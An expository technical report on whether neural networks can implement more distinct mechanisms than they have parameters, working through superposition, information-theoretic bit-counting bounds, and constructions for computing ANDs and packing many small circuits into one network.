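# Can a neural network implement more distinct mechanisms than it has parameters?

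## What counts as a distinct mechanism, and what there is to count

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them little by little until the network does its task well. The network computes intermediate values in units called neurons, which are arranged in layers. A layer can represent more properties of the input than it has neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, ask whether a network could similarly carry out more separate operations than it has weights.

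The answer depends on what counts as a separate operation. If a designer could have chosen each operation independently of the others, the number of bits in the weights limits the count to about the number of weights. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) drew roughly this conclusion in *Circuits in Superposition*, arguing that a layer can represent more properties than it has dimensions, but a network cannot have more distinct operations than weights. Under looser meanings of "operation" or "mechanism", the count can be far higher, and in one case infinite.

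### A layer with twelve weights

Take a layer that receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and has three neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds the four products, and passes the sum through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Neuron j therefore outputs

aⱼ = max(0, wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + wⱼ₃x₃ + wⱼ₄x₄).

Three neurons with four weights each have twelve weights in total. Most real layers also add a constant, the bias, to each sum, but this example leaves out those three extra parameters. The ReLU matters because without it, a stack of any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

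For any given input, the layer's three outputs form a point in a three-dimensional activation space. Its twelve weights form a point in a twelve-dimensional weight space. The activation point changes with the input, but the weights change only during training.

In large networks, the two spaces differ in size much more than three and twelve do. A layer that takes in D numbers and has D neurons has D² weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a small language model in which a single weight matrix connects 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, and so has about 2.4 million entries. It would therefore not be very odd for a network to have more operations than neurons, but saying that it has more operations than weights is a much stronger claim.

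### Two features in one dimension

A feature is a property of the input that one can read from a layer's activations, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. In the simplest picture, each feature has a direction in activation space. A feature that is present shifts the activations along its direction, and the shifts from several features add up. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions.

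The idea appeared earlier in neuroscience and signal processing, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the standard demonstration in neural networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. With 20 features, five dimensions and most features present at once, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features sparser, so that fewer were present on any one input, the network began to store extra features along shared directions. A version without the final ReLU did not do this at any level of sparsity.

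The smallest case is easy to check by hand. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each either absent (0) or present (1), and the single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores both. ReLU(h) is the estimate of f₁, and ReLU(−h) is the estimate of f₂.

| f₁ | f₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | correct |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | correct |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | correct |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | misses both |

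When both features are present they cancel, and the result is the same as for an input with neither, so no readout can tell the two cases apart. The scheme still works well when the features are rare. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the error when each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. Sharing the dimension then fails with probability p², which is one input in ten thousand if each feature is present on one input in a hundred. Giving the whole dimension to f₁ and always guessing that f₂ is absent fails on one input in a hundred. The expected total squared error is 2p² with sharing and p without it, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

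The readout needs its ReLUs. A linear readout, which only multiplies h by a constant and adds another, can account for at most half of the variance in either feature, no matter how rare the features are. This is because f₂ contributes as much to the variance of h as f₁ does, and a linear readout can't discard the values of h on one side of zero.

### Representing features is not computing them

Wider layers remove much of this difficulty. A space with D dimensions has room for only D directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number that fit at nearly right angles grows exponentially with D. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result in geometry. A thousand dimensions can therefore hold a vast number of features that overlap one another only slightly, whereas the two features in one dimension had to sit on the same line.

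A linear readout can tolerate small overlaps between feature directions if few features are active at once. Suppose that at most k features are active on any input, with values between −1 and 1, and that every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k. The active features then add at most ε of stray signal to the readout of any other feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, used this argument to prove that a width proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read them all linearly to a fixed accuracy. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width. They also proved that the required width grows almost as fast as k², however the features are arranged. If the readout is nonlinear and can search for the sparsest list of features that fits the activations, a width proportional to k log(m/k)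 is enough.

This exponential result for storage does not automatically carry over to operations. The storage theorem takes the feature values as given and shows only that they can be recovered after compression. It does not cover how a network would compute a new value from them, such as "f₁ and f₂ are both present", which requires suitable weights. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for broad families of logical tasks, storing features and computing with them differ exponentially in the number of neurons they need.

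In the construction from *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025), the number of small circuits a layer can run grows with the square of its width, while the number of features it can merely store grows exponentially. The paper explains the difference by how circuits use activations and weights. Only a few circuits are active on any given input, and the rest take up no room in the layer's activations, but the weights still have to implement all of them.

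### Four meanings of "distinct mechanism"

This report has so far used "operation" without defining it, and the literature has no agreed definition. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "mechanism" for any organisation of activations, features or transformations that together produce a particular behaviour. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), some approaches look for mechanisms in single neurons, others in feature directions, and others in the path that a network's state follows over time. This variety causes few problems when explaining one behaviour, but it makes counting difficult because at least four different things are called mechanisms, and their numbers have different limits.

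In the strictest sense, a mechanism is an operation that someone could have chosen independently of the network's other operations. Adler and Shavit's main example is a list of ANDs, where an AND outputs 1 exactly when both of its inputs are 1. Four inputs form six possible pairs, so if a network has three outputs, each computing the AND of a different pair, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible lists. Each list requires different behaviour, so no two can share a setting of the weights. Longer lists allow more possibilities, and the weights need enough distinguishable settings to cover them all. This is the meaning under which the number of bits in the weights limits the number of mechanisms, and it is the natural one for asking how much a network can do. From here on, "mechanism" has this meaning unless another is specified.

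People also say that a network computes any function that can be read from its activations. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single layer from which linear readouts recover, with small error, the AND of every pair among m features. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs, and for very large m the pairs outnumber the layer's weights. But these functions come as a set, and one cannot swap the AND of features 3 and 7 for an unrelated function while keeping the others the same. Each readout also has its own coefficients, which are not among the layer's weights. If readouts are unrestricted, the count becomes meaningless, because one can read a₁ + a₂, a₁ + 2a₂, a₁ + 3a₂ and so on without end from two activations. A function that can be read from the activations also need not affect what the network does next. Shi and colleagues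 point out that all the pairwise ANDs can be read even from suitable random, untrained layers.

Behaviours that the input selects are a different case. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that one fixed transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can compute every computable function if it receives the right prompt, assuming exact arithmetic inside the network. There are infinitely many such functions, and the transformer has finitely many weights with finitely many bits, so it cannot store them all. Instead, the prompt contains a program for the desired function, and the transformer executes it step by step, writing out intermediate results as it goes. This network has infinitely many mechanisms if we count behaviours, but its weights specify something more like one, an interpreter for programs, and the prompt supplies the remaining bits.

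Finally, a mechanism may be a component in an analyst's decomposition of a trained network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for mechanisms among vectors in the same space that must add up to the original. In their example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might involve neurons in several layers and still correspond to one vector in weight space.

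The number of such components depends partly on the analyst's choices. Bushnaq and colleagues, who say they start without strong assumptions about what a mechanism is, allowed for 38,912 components in their model of 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 in use. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) allowed for 24,576 in a single weight matrix of GPT-2 small, an older language model. One could even count the entire network as one component, and only the further requirement that components be simple rules this out. The counts can be informative about how a network works, but they don't measure how many operations its weights could hold.

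### Independent and overlapping directions

Geometry seems to limit the number of mechanisms to the number of parameters. A trained network is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per parameter, and a space of N dimensions can contain at most N linearly independent vectors, meaning vectors none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that there can be no "overcomplete basis of task vectors", that is, no set of separately usable tasks with more members than weight space has dimensions.

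Geometry alone does not limit the number of mechanisms to the number of parameters, because a space of N dimensions contains any number of overlapping vectors. Overlapping vectors can also be useful, as activation space shows. In one toy network from Elhage and colleagues, five features share two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The network uses all five directions, although at most two are linearly independent.

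Admittedly, sparsity limits interference in the pentagon but not between overlapping components in weight space. On a typical input, only one or two of the pentagon's five terms are present in the sum, whereas the weights are always the sum of all the components, including those the current input doesn't use.

Even so, the number of dimensions does not set the limit. Suppose a designer records two independent on/off choices, s₁ and s₂, in a single weight w = s₁ + 2s₂. The vectors for the two choices are the numbers 1 and 2, which lie on the same line and so are linearly dependent. But w takes a different value (0, 1, 2 or 3) for each of the four combinations, so both choices can be recovered. Networks can also do this decoding themselves. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes networks built by theorists whose ReLUs extract individual binary digits from a weight and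 act on them, though these networks often need far more precision than real hardware offers.

With unlimited precision, one weight could record any number of choices in this way, but finite precision limits the number. For example, if a weight must lie between −1 and 1, and values closer together than 0.01 are indistinguishable, it has at most 201 distinct values, which is enough to record seven on/off choices but not eight.

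## Counting bits: how many independently chosen operations the weights can specify

A network with N weights, each with b usable bits, has at most 2^(Nb) different settings. Suppose a designer wants it to carry out T mechanisms and picks each one freely from a menu of 2^k possibilities, so that it takes k bits to specify one mechanism. The designer then has 2^(Tk) combinations to choose from. Every combination demands different behaviour and so needs a setting of its own, which means that

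Tk ≤ Nb, or equivalently T ≤ N × b/k.

The number of mechanisms can therefore exceed the number of weights only if specifying a mechanism takes fewer bits than a weight holds. A million 8-bit weights can specify at most half a million mechanisms that take 16 bits each, or at most two million that take 4 bits each. If the choices restrict one another, for instance because no two outputs may be the same, the number of bits needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted combinations.

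This bit count is an upper bound, and a network may fall far short of it. The twelve-weight layer described earlier has 96 bits at eight bits per weight, while a list of three different pairwise ANDs of four inputs takes only log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits. Yet that layer can't compute even one AND, because it has no biases. For a neuron to output 0 when only x₁ is on, the weight on x₁ must be zero or negative, and so must the weight on x₂ for the same reason. The weighted sum is then also zero or negative when both inputs are on, so the neuron outputs 0 instead of 1.

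### How many bits a weight can use

In theory, a weight is a real number with infinitely many digits, so it isn't obvious that b is finite. In *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks*, Baldi and Vershynin (2019) define an architecture's capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions it can compute as its weights vary. If a network with W weights has a capacity of C bits, each weight stores at most C/W bits on average, whatever its precision, because extra digits count only if they change the function the network computes.

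The simplest case is a threshold neuron, which outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two on/off inputs there are 16 possible functions, and the neuron can compute 14 of them (all except "exactly one input is on" and its opposite). Its capacity is therefore log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits, no matter how many digits its two weights and threshold have. Xie (2026), in *Boolean Threshold Functions, Neuron Capacity, and Memory Retrieval*, proved that the capacity for n inputs is n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits, with an error that shrinks very fast as n grows. For 1,000 inputs this is about 991,000 bits, or roughly 990 for each of the neuron's 1,001 parameters.

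So the limit is finite, but much higher than the 8 or 32 bits of an ordinary number format. The same is true of whole networks of threshold neurons. Baldi and Vershynin show that if all layers have n neurons, the capacity is between a constant fraction of n and n bits per weight. A narrow layer lowers the number of bits per weight for every layer after it, because q on-off neurons can pass on only 2^q patterns.

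Sparse inputs also lower b, which matters because superposition depends on sparsity. The figure of 990 bits assumes that the neuron must respond correctly to all 2^1000 combinations of its inputs. If at most two inputs are ever on together, only 500,501 combinations remain, and Baldi and Vershynin's upper bound for a restricted set of inputs is about 10.4 bits per parameter. More than two thirds of a 32-bit weight would then be wasted on such a neuron. A ReLU neuron outputs a graded value instead of a yes or no, so this number does not carry over to it, but it is probably still true that a format's 32 bits are only an upper limit on b, which may be much smaller.

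Since only the product Nb matters, a few very precise weights can in principle replace many coarse ones. In an extreme case, Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026) approximate any continuous function of d ≥ 2 variables to any accuracy with d + 1 specially designed neurons (*Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*). Nearly all the information is stored in one enormous integer weight, whose length in bits must still grow as fast as information theory requires. Some constructions for memorising arbitrary facts also use a modest number of very precise weights.

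Some settings of the weights are also duplicates, because reordering a hidden layer's neurons along with their weights doesn't change the network's function. A layer of 1,000 neurons can be ordered in 1,000! ways, so this duplication reduces the capacity of the weights by up to 8,529 bits. That is negligible if the weights into and out of the layer hold 16 million bits.

### One architecture and a string of bits

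Adler and Shavit turned the counting argument into a theorem about computation in superposition. In their model, a fixed architecture receives an input and a string of bits. The string contains the parameters, and it alone determines which function from some family the architecture computes. The architecture can use the string in any way, with any wiring and any activation function. It need not even be computable, so a clever design can't get around the bound.

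Their main family consists of the lists of ANDs described earlier, in which the order of the outputs matters. For m on/off inputs, m′ outputs and P = m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, the number of lists is

P × (P − 1) × … × (P − m′ + 1).

The proof treats the parameters as a message. Suppose the family has 1,024 functions that Alice and Bob have numbered in advance. To send Bob a ten-bit message, Alice finds the function with that number and sends its parameter string. Bob runs the architecture with this string on every possible input and records the outputs. No two functions in the family give the same outputs on every input, so Bob can tell which function Alice chose and recover the ten bits. If the strings were generally much shorter than ten bits, Alice and Bob could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible because there are fewer short strings than messages.

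By the theorem, almost every function in a family of R functions needs a string of at least about log₂ R bits. If the strings can differ in length, many functions can have strings one or two bits shorter than log₂ R, but at most about one in a thousand can have a string more than ten bits shorter. In a network with a fixed number of weights of fixed size, all the strings have the same length, so log₂ R is an exact minimum.

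Any fixed set of m′ pairs, one for each AND, can appear in m′! different orders, so there are at least m′! lists, and log₂(m′!) is roughly m′ log₂ m′ − 1.44m′. The parameters must therefore contain Ω(m′ log m′) bits, where Ω means "grows at least this fast, ignoring constant factors". (O, used below, is the corresponding upper limit.) The number of bits needed per AND therefore grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

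### Networks that make mistakes

Trained networks are rarely right on every input, so the message argument doesn't directly apply to them. If the members of a family differ on only one input, a single network that always gives the same answer on that input can be almost perfect for every member, and it needs no parameters to tell them apart.

Adler and Shavit deal with this by choosing a subset of the family in which any two functions differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, where ε is the largest fraction the network may get wrong and is below one half. Bob runs the network and picks the function in the subset that comes closest to its outputs. He always picks the right one, because two functions that each matched the network on all but a fraction ε of the inputs could differ from each other on at most 2ε of them, and the subset contains no such pair. Error-correcting codes work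 the same way, with codewords in place of functions. The parameters therefore need at least as many bits as it takes to identify a member of the subset.

A simpler task from the same paper, in which the network moves each input to a new position, shows how much this loses. There are 1,000! ways to rearrange 1,000 positions, so specifying one takes about 8,529 bits. Adler and Shavit show that if the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, there are still at least ((1 − 2ε) × 1,000)! rearrangements that differ enough to be told apart despite the errors. If ε is one tenth, that is 800!, or about 6,567 bits, so a fairly generous allowance for errors lowers the bound by less than a quarter.

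With ANDs, the result depends on which inputs are tested. There are 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 inputs, and a list of 1,000 ANDs contains only 1,000 of them. If the test consists of all inputs with two features on, a network that always outputs zeros is right 99.8% of the time. Adler and Shavit therefore test only on the m′ inputs that switch on exactly one of the listed ANDs. On these the network has to turn on the right output, much as in the rearrangement task, and the bound of Ω(m′ log m′) bits holds for any fixed error rate below one half. Shi and colleagues rightly stress this condition when they restate the theorem, because a network that computed none of the ANDs could still have a very low error rate on ordinary inputs.

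This version of the proof fixes the set of pairs and varies only their order, so all the bits it counts record which output corresponds to which pair. Counting these bits seems reasonable for a network's final outputs, because the user expects each answer in a particular place. It is less clear that they should count for intermediate features, because the next layer's weights can adapt to any order.

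If the order doesn't matter, the bound is much weaker. For networks without errors, the count is the number of ways to choose m′ pairs out of P, which requires at least log₂(P/m′) bits per AND. For networks with errors, Adler and Shavit start from 2m′ candidate pairs and look for selections of m′ pairs that differ from one another in at least m′/2 places. They find at least e^(m′/8) such selections, provided that m′ is at most half of all pairs and the error rate is below one eighth. This gives about 0.18 bits per AND, so the bound would allow an 8-bit weight to account for about 44 ANDs. They acknowledge that their results may overstate the limits for tasks where order doesn't matter.

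### From bits to neurons

The bound on bits also gives a bound on neurons if the network has a constant number of layers, each with an n × n weight matrix, and each weight holds a constant number of bits. The total number of bits is then proportional to n². This total must be at least on the order of m′ log m′, so the network needs a width of Ω(√(m′ log m′)) neurons. Equivalently, a network of width n can compute at most O(n²/log n) features. Adler and Shavit describe this as the first limit on the number of computed features that grows more slowly than exponentially with the width. They also conclude that a network's parameter count gives a good idea of how many features it computes.

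That is a fair summary for lists like these, but it ignores constant and logarithmic factors, which decide whether the count can exceed the number of weights. Ten 1,000 × 1,000 matrices have ten million weights. At 8 bits per weight they hold 80 million bits, and recording the order of the list alone limits the network to about 3.9 million ANDs. At 32 bits per weight the limit is about 14.3 million, which is more than the number of weights. Both figures are compatible with O(n²/log n). If b stays fixed as the list grows, recording the order eventually takes more bits per AND than a weight holds, but for 32-bit weights this happens only at around 12 billion ANDs.

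### Routing ANDs through shared channels

Adler and Shavit construct a network that comes near the lower bound, using O(√m′ log m′) neurons per layer and O(m′ log² m′) parameters in all. Its inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and its answers are exactly right as long as at most two inputs are on.

Each input feature is assigned to a small random set of neurons. When the feature is present, it adds 1 to every neuron in its set, and a later step can detect it by averaging those neurons. The average is at least 1 if the feature is present. If it is absent, the average is close to zero because random sets overlap little, so a cutoff at one half separates the two cases.

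Now suppose that each input occurs in only one AND. The construction gives every AND a random set of neurons as well, which Adler and Shavit call its output channel. The layer then works as follows:

1. The weights read off the two inputs of an AND and send both to all the neurons in its channel.
2. Each of these neurons receives 2 if both inputs are on, 1 if one is on, and 0 if neither is.
3. A bias of −1 followed by a ReLU turns these values into 1, 0 and 0, which is the AND.
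4. The next weights average over the channel and write the result to a new random set of neurons, where a further cutoff removes the remaining noise.

The procedure doesn't need to hold the full list of m inputs or m′ outputs, because unpacking the features and packing them again are both matrix multiplications with nothing nonlinear between them. One can multiply the two large matrices in advance and store only the n × n product. The ReLUs act only on the n neurons.

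Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 ANDs need about 315 neurons, with about ten in each channel, so each neuron belongs to about 32 channels. This sharing works because only two inputs are on. If a channel receives one of them, it gets a 1, which the bias cancels. Noise remains only where both signals happen to reach a neuron that serves other channels, and later averaging dilutes it.

Inputs that occur in many ANDs are harder to handle because they must send their signals to many channels, which together cover a large part of the layer. The limit is about m′^(1/4) ANDs per input, or about ten when there are 10,000 ANDs. An input at this limit reaches about m′^(1/4) log m′ of the layer's √m′ log m′ neurons, so two such inputs overlap by chance in about log m′ neurons, which is as many as a real channel has.

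Adler and Shavit give each busy input, meaning one above this limit, a large random set of neurons that does not depend on its partners. The overlap between two such sets serves as the channel for the AND of their inputs. The network has room for these large sets because few inputs can be busy. With 10,000 ANDs, for example, at most 2,000 inputs can occur in more than ten each. An AND of a busy and a quiet input uses a mixture of the two methods. Inputs that occur in more than √m′ ANDs get neurons of their own, along with an extra neuron that detects when two of them are on at once and silences the part of the network that would otherwise fill with false signals.

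The random choices occasionally produce wrong answers, but the designer can test every pair of inputs in advance and draw again if any fail. Each layer outputs exact zeros and ones, so errors don't build up from layer to layer.

The parameters need only a constant number of bits each on average if they are stored in a variable-length code and unpacked before use. In an ordinary number format they need slightly more, O(log log m′) bits each. With the variable-length code, the total is O(m′ log² m′) bits, a factor of log m′ above the lower bound. So the network shares neurons very effectively but uses weights less efficiently. For 1,000 ANDs it has about 100 weights per AND in each matrix, ignoring constants, and the number of ANDs never comes close to exceeding the number of weights.

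It also scales poorly to inputs with many active features. For up to v active features, the number of neurons grows by a factor of order v × 2^v × log m, and v × 2^v is already 10,240 when v = 10.

### What one AND costs

The number of bits needed to specify an AND depends heavily on which other choices the designer is still free to make. For m = 1,000 inputs and their 499,500 pairs, exact counting gives the following.

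| What the designer chooses | Bits in total | Bits per AND | Most ANDs per 8-bit weight | Most ANDs per 32-bit weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordered list of 1,000 pairs | 18,929 | 18.9 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 pairs in any order | 10,399 | 10.4 | 0.77 | 3.1 |
| Half of all pairs in any order | 499,490 | 2.0 | 4 | 16 |
| All pairs in any order | 0 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

In the top row, specifying the pair for each output means choosing one of 499,500, which takes 18.9 bits. An 8-bit weight can't hold that much, so the network needs at least 2,367 weights for its 1,000 ANDs. With 32-bit weights the minimum drops to 592, and the bit count no longer rules out having more ANDs than weights. With more than about 93,000 inputs, specifying a pair takes more than 32 bits, so a short ordered list again needs more weights than it has ANDs, even with 32-bit weights.

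Ignoring the order of the ANDs saves log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8.5 per AND. This lowers the minimum to 1,300 weights at 8 bits each, or 325 at 32 bits each. A network with so few weights may not exist, and Adler and Shavit's construction uses far more.

If the designer chooses half of the 499,500 pairs to AND, each pair requires a yes-or-no decision, which takes about one bit to specify. That is about two bits per chosen AND, so even 8-bit weights could specify about four ANDs each.

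Beyond the halfway point, the total number of bits falls while the number of ANDs continues to rise. A network that computes all but 1,000 of the ANDs takes as many bits to specify as one that computes only 1,000, because listing the exceptions is enough. Its 498,500 ANDs need only 0.02 bits each. Calling them independently chosen operations would be misleading, because the designer chose only which 1,000 to leave out. If the designer also fixes the order of the outputs, the total no longer falls, and an ordered list of all 499,500 pairs takes 17.5 bits per AND.

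### A family of functions and a single function

When the network must compute the AND of all pairs and their order doesn't matter, the family has only one member, so the bound is zero. The same is true of any single function, however complicated, because an architecture could have that function wired in and need no parameter string. Adler and Shavit say explicitly that their theorem sets no minimum for any particular function. It applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every member of a family, depending on its parameters, and even then a few members may have short strings. For example, "the AND of each input with the next one" gives an ordered list of nearly 1,000 ANDs for 1,000 inputs, but a designer who knows the rule can state it in a few bits.

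This is why Hänni and colleagues' single layer, which makes all pairwise ANDs readable, doesn't contradict the lower bound, even though it has fewer weights than there are pairs when m is large.

The distinction also matters for making networks smaller. Adler and Shavit present their bound as a limit on pruning (deleting weights), on storing weights with fewer bits, and on distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. The limit holds if the smaller network must still be able to implement any task in the family. But people who compress a trained network usually want to keep one function, which may have a much shorter description than the original weights. Shi and colleagues point out that before applying the theorem to a model, one would have to show that the model's task meets its assumptions.

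A trained language model is likewise one function. Adler and Shavit suggest applying the argument to the untrained architecture, which could come to compute many different functions depending on its training text. If any two sufficiently different shuffles of an r-word text led to clearly different models, the weights would need Ω(r log r) bits. Adler and Shavit don't try to prove that premise, and there is reason to doubt it. Shuffling preserves the frequency of each word but destroys nearly everything else a model could learn, so two models trained on different shuffles might both predict words by frequency alone and behave almost identically. They would differ clearly only if they had memorised the order of their training text. If the text is long enough, most shuffles can't be memorised, because a network with Nb bits has only 2^(Nb) settings, far fewer than the number of shuffles.

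## Packing many small networks into one large network

Adler and Shavit use shared channels to compute ANDs. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel extend this technique from single logical operations to whole neural networks. They start with T small networks, each with n parameters and its own task, and build one large network that can do all T tasks, provided that each input requires only a few of them. If at most z small networks are active at a time, the large network needs about zTn parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a fixed z, the number of small networks grows in proportion to the number of weights in the large one. If the small networks shared no neurons, the number of small networks would grow only in proportion to the number of neurons.

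Bushnaq and Mendel claim that a network can't have more distinct operations than weights, and they summarize this as "no superposition in parameter space". They offer it as a tentative lesson about real networks. They designed the construction to make proofs easy, and they don't know whether real data is sparse in a way that would lead training to find anything similar.

Bushnaq and Mendel's reason for the limit is the bit count from the previous section, with the small networks as the mechanisms. Whatever the details of the construction, the large network's weights must hold at least as many bits as it takes to specify all the small networks. They expect that better designs could remove the logarithmic factors, but they doubt that any design could use fewer parameters than the small networks have in total.

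### From bits to parameters

This argument limits the number of bits. To get the claimed limit on the number of parameters, suppose that every parameter in the small and large networks uses b bits, and that a designer can set all the small networks' parameters independently. The small networks then need Tnb bits and the large network holds Nb, so Tn ≤ N.

Neither assumption has to hold. If the small networks have one-bit weights and the large network has 8-bit weights, counting bits requires only that Tn ≤ 8N, so the small networks could have eight times as many parameters in total as the large network. But this doesn't allow more small networks than weights unless each small network has fewer than eight parameters. A circuit with ten neurons per layer has 100 weights per layer, which even at one bit each hold more information than three 32-bit weights. So the claim is quite safe for circuits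 of any substantial size. Counting bits leaves room for exceptions only when the operations are very small and chosen from a short list, such as the ANDs that take two bits each.

Whether the circuits are independent matters more. If all T circuits have the same weights and differ only in which inputs they act on, one copy of the weights and a rule for where to apply it may specify them all. The bit argument then doesn't limit T to anything near N/n. If circuits use one another's outputs, the description gets longer because it must also include the connections between them.

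Whether a network can get close to the bit limit depends on how much the circuits disturb one another when they share neurons.

### Copying each circuit neuron onto several large neurons

Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected construction in June 2025. The large network has D neurons per layer, and each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a D × D weight matrix and applies a ReLU. The network implements T circuits, each of which is a small network with the same number of layers but only d neurons per layer. Together the circuits have Td neurons per layer, which is more than D, so they have to share the large network's neurons.

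The construction assumes that at most z circuits are active on any input and that every neuron of an inactive circuit outputs zero. A little noise in an inactive circuit's input must not change this. The weights of different circuits should also be uncorrelated. The design then goes as follows:

1. Divide the D neurons of a layer into d groups of D/d neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second neuron into the second group, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit are often active together, and this keeps them apart.
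2. Within its group, copy each circuit neuron onto S large neurons. Choose the sets so that any two circuits share at most one neuron per group.
3. To read a circuit neuron, average its S copies.
4. For each circuit, build a D × D matrix that reads the circuit's d neurons in this way, multiplies them by the circuit's own d × d weights, and writes each result onto S neurons of the next layer. Add the T matrices together to get the weights of the large layer.
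5. Reshuffle the sets of neurons among the circuits in every layer, so that circuits that share a neuron in one layer don't keep meeting in later ones.

As a formula, step 4 is W = Σₜ EₜwₜUₜ, where Uₜ averages the copies of circuit t, wₜ contains the circuit's own weights, and Eₜ writes the results onto the new copies.

In step 2, Linsefors and Bushnaq space the S copies evenly and vary the spacing from circuit to circuit. With S = 3, a circuit on neurons 0, 1 and 2 and another on neurons 0, 2 and 4 would share two neurons, so spacings 1 and 2 can't be used together. Spacings of 1 and 5 are fine, because {0, 1, 2} and {0, 5, 10} share only neuron 0. A rule based on prime factors gives spacings for which no two circuits share more than one neuron.

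The sharing rule alone limits the number of circuits. A group of D/d neurons contains (D/d)(D/d − 1)/2 pairs, each circuit uses S(S − 1)/2 of them, and no two circuits may use the same pair. If D = 1,000 and d = 10, each group has 100 neurons and 4,950 pairs, which allows at most 4,950 circuits with two copies of each neuron, or 330 with six.

### Three sources of error

If the network contained only one circuit, all the copies of a neuron would have the same value and their average would be exact. With many circuits, the outputs of the active ones interfere with the others.

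Suppose that circuit A is active and one of its neurons outputs 1, while circuit B is inactive but shares one of that neuron's S copies. The readout for B averages S large neurons, one of which contains a 1 that belongs to A, so the result is 1/S instead of 0. Linsefors and Bushnaq call this the embedding overlap error. A's neuron occupies S of the D/d neurons in its group and B has S chances to hit one of them, so the two overlap with a probability of about S²d/D. The mean squared error is therefore

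(S²d/D) × (1/S)² = d/D.

With z active circuits, the average error is about zd/D for an inactive circuit and (z − 1)d/D for an active one, because a circuit doesn't interfere with itself. Increasing the number of copies, S, doesn't change this average, but it reduces the worst-case error. A circuit that overlaps with all z active ones has an error of z/S, so S should be considerably larger than z.

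A false reading in an inactive circuit does harm only if it spreads to an active one, which can happen in the next layer. The inactive circuit's weights multiply the false reading and add the result to the inputs of the neurons the circuit uses in that layer. If only inactive circuits use a neuron, this noise is too small to raise its weighted sum above zero, so the ReLU removes it. But some of the neurons also belong to an active circuit. Those neurons are on, so they pass the noise along with the signal into the active circuit's readout.

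This is the propagation error. About T inactive circuits each have a squared error of zd/D, and each passes a fraction d/D of it on to a given active circuit, by the same overlap calculation as before. The result is

T × (zd/D) × (d/D) = zTd²/D².

The factor T is there because the weights, unlike the activations, always include all T circuits.

Propagation can't occur before layer 2, because the designer chooses how to place the inputs. The designer can apply each circuit's first weights at that stage and write the results directly onto the right neurons. The first layer then only applies its ReLUs, and inactive circuits have no false readings to pass on. From layer 2 onward, the large network's weights must act on the previous layer's output. The active circuits collect a similar amount of new noise in each of these layers, so after l layers their mean squared error is about (l − 1)zTd²/D².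 Noise in the inactive circuits doesn't build up, because the ReLUs remove most of it in each layer.

Noise can also push a neuron across zero, wrongly turning its ReLU on or off. Linsefors and Bushnaq show that this third error adds nothing important. If noise turns a neuron on, the error in its output is smaller than the noise, and if noise turns it off, the neuron blocks the noise and loses only a signal smaller than that noise. The estimates for the other two errors already include all the noise on neurons that active circuits use, so they cover both cases.

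Experiments with a single computing layer therefore miss the largest error. Linsefors trained some toy networks of this kind and found that their circuits settled on small sets of neurons only when she added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer. She calls this result very preliminary and thinks the squared-error loss she used was probably the wrong choice. Still, it fits the reasoning behind the construction. Any connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through, so a circuit should use only a small fraction of the neurons.

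Most neurons do not have to be off, however. In GPT-2, neurons of this type are on about 20% of the time, much more often than in the construction. A network can also block noise with pairs of neurons. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0, where both neurons are off, and above 1, where both are on. There is some evidence that language models suppress noise in some way. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who disturbed the activations of large language models and found signs of error correction specific to individual features.

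### What was wrong with the first version

The 2024 construction did not contain the noise well enough. It also copied each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network, but after each layer it wrote the circuits' outputs back to a residual stream, a shared list of numbers to which every layer adds its results. Linsefors repeated the error calculation and matched Bushnaq and Mendel's result for one layer, but found that the noise grew far too much over several layers. Bushnaq later traced the mistake to the matrix that wrote to the residual stream. This matrix summed a separate readout for each of the T circuits, which is very noisy.

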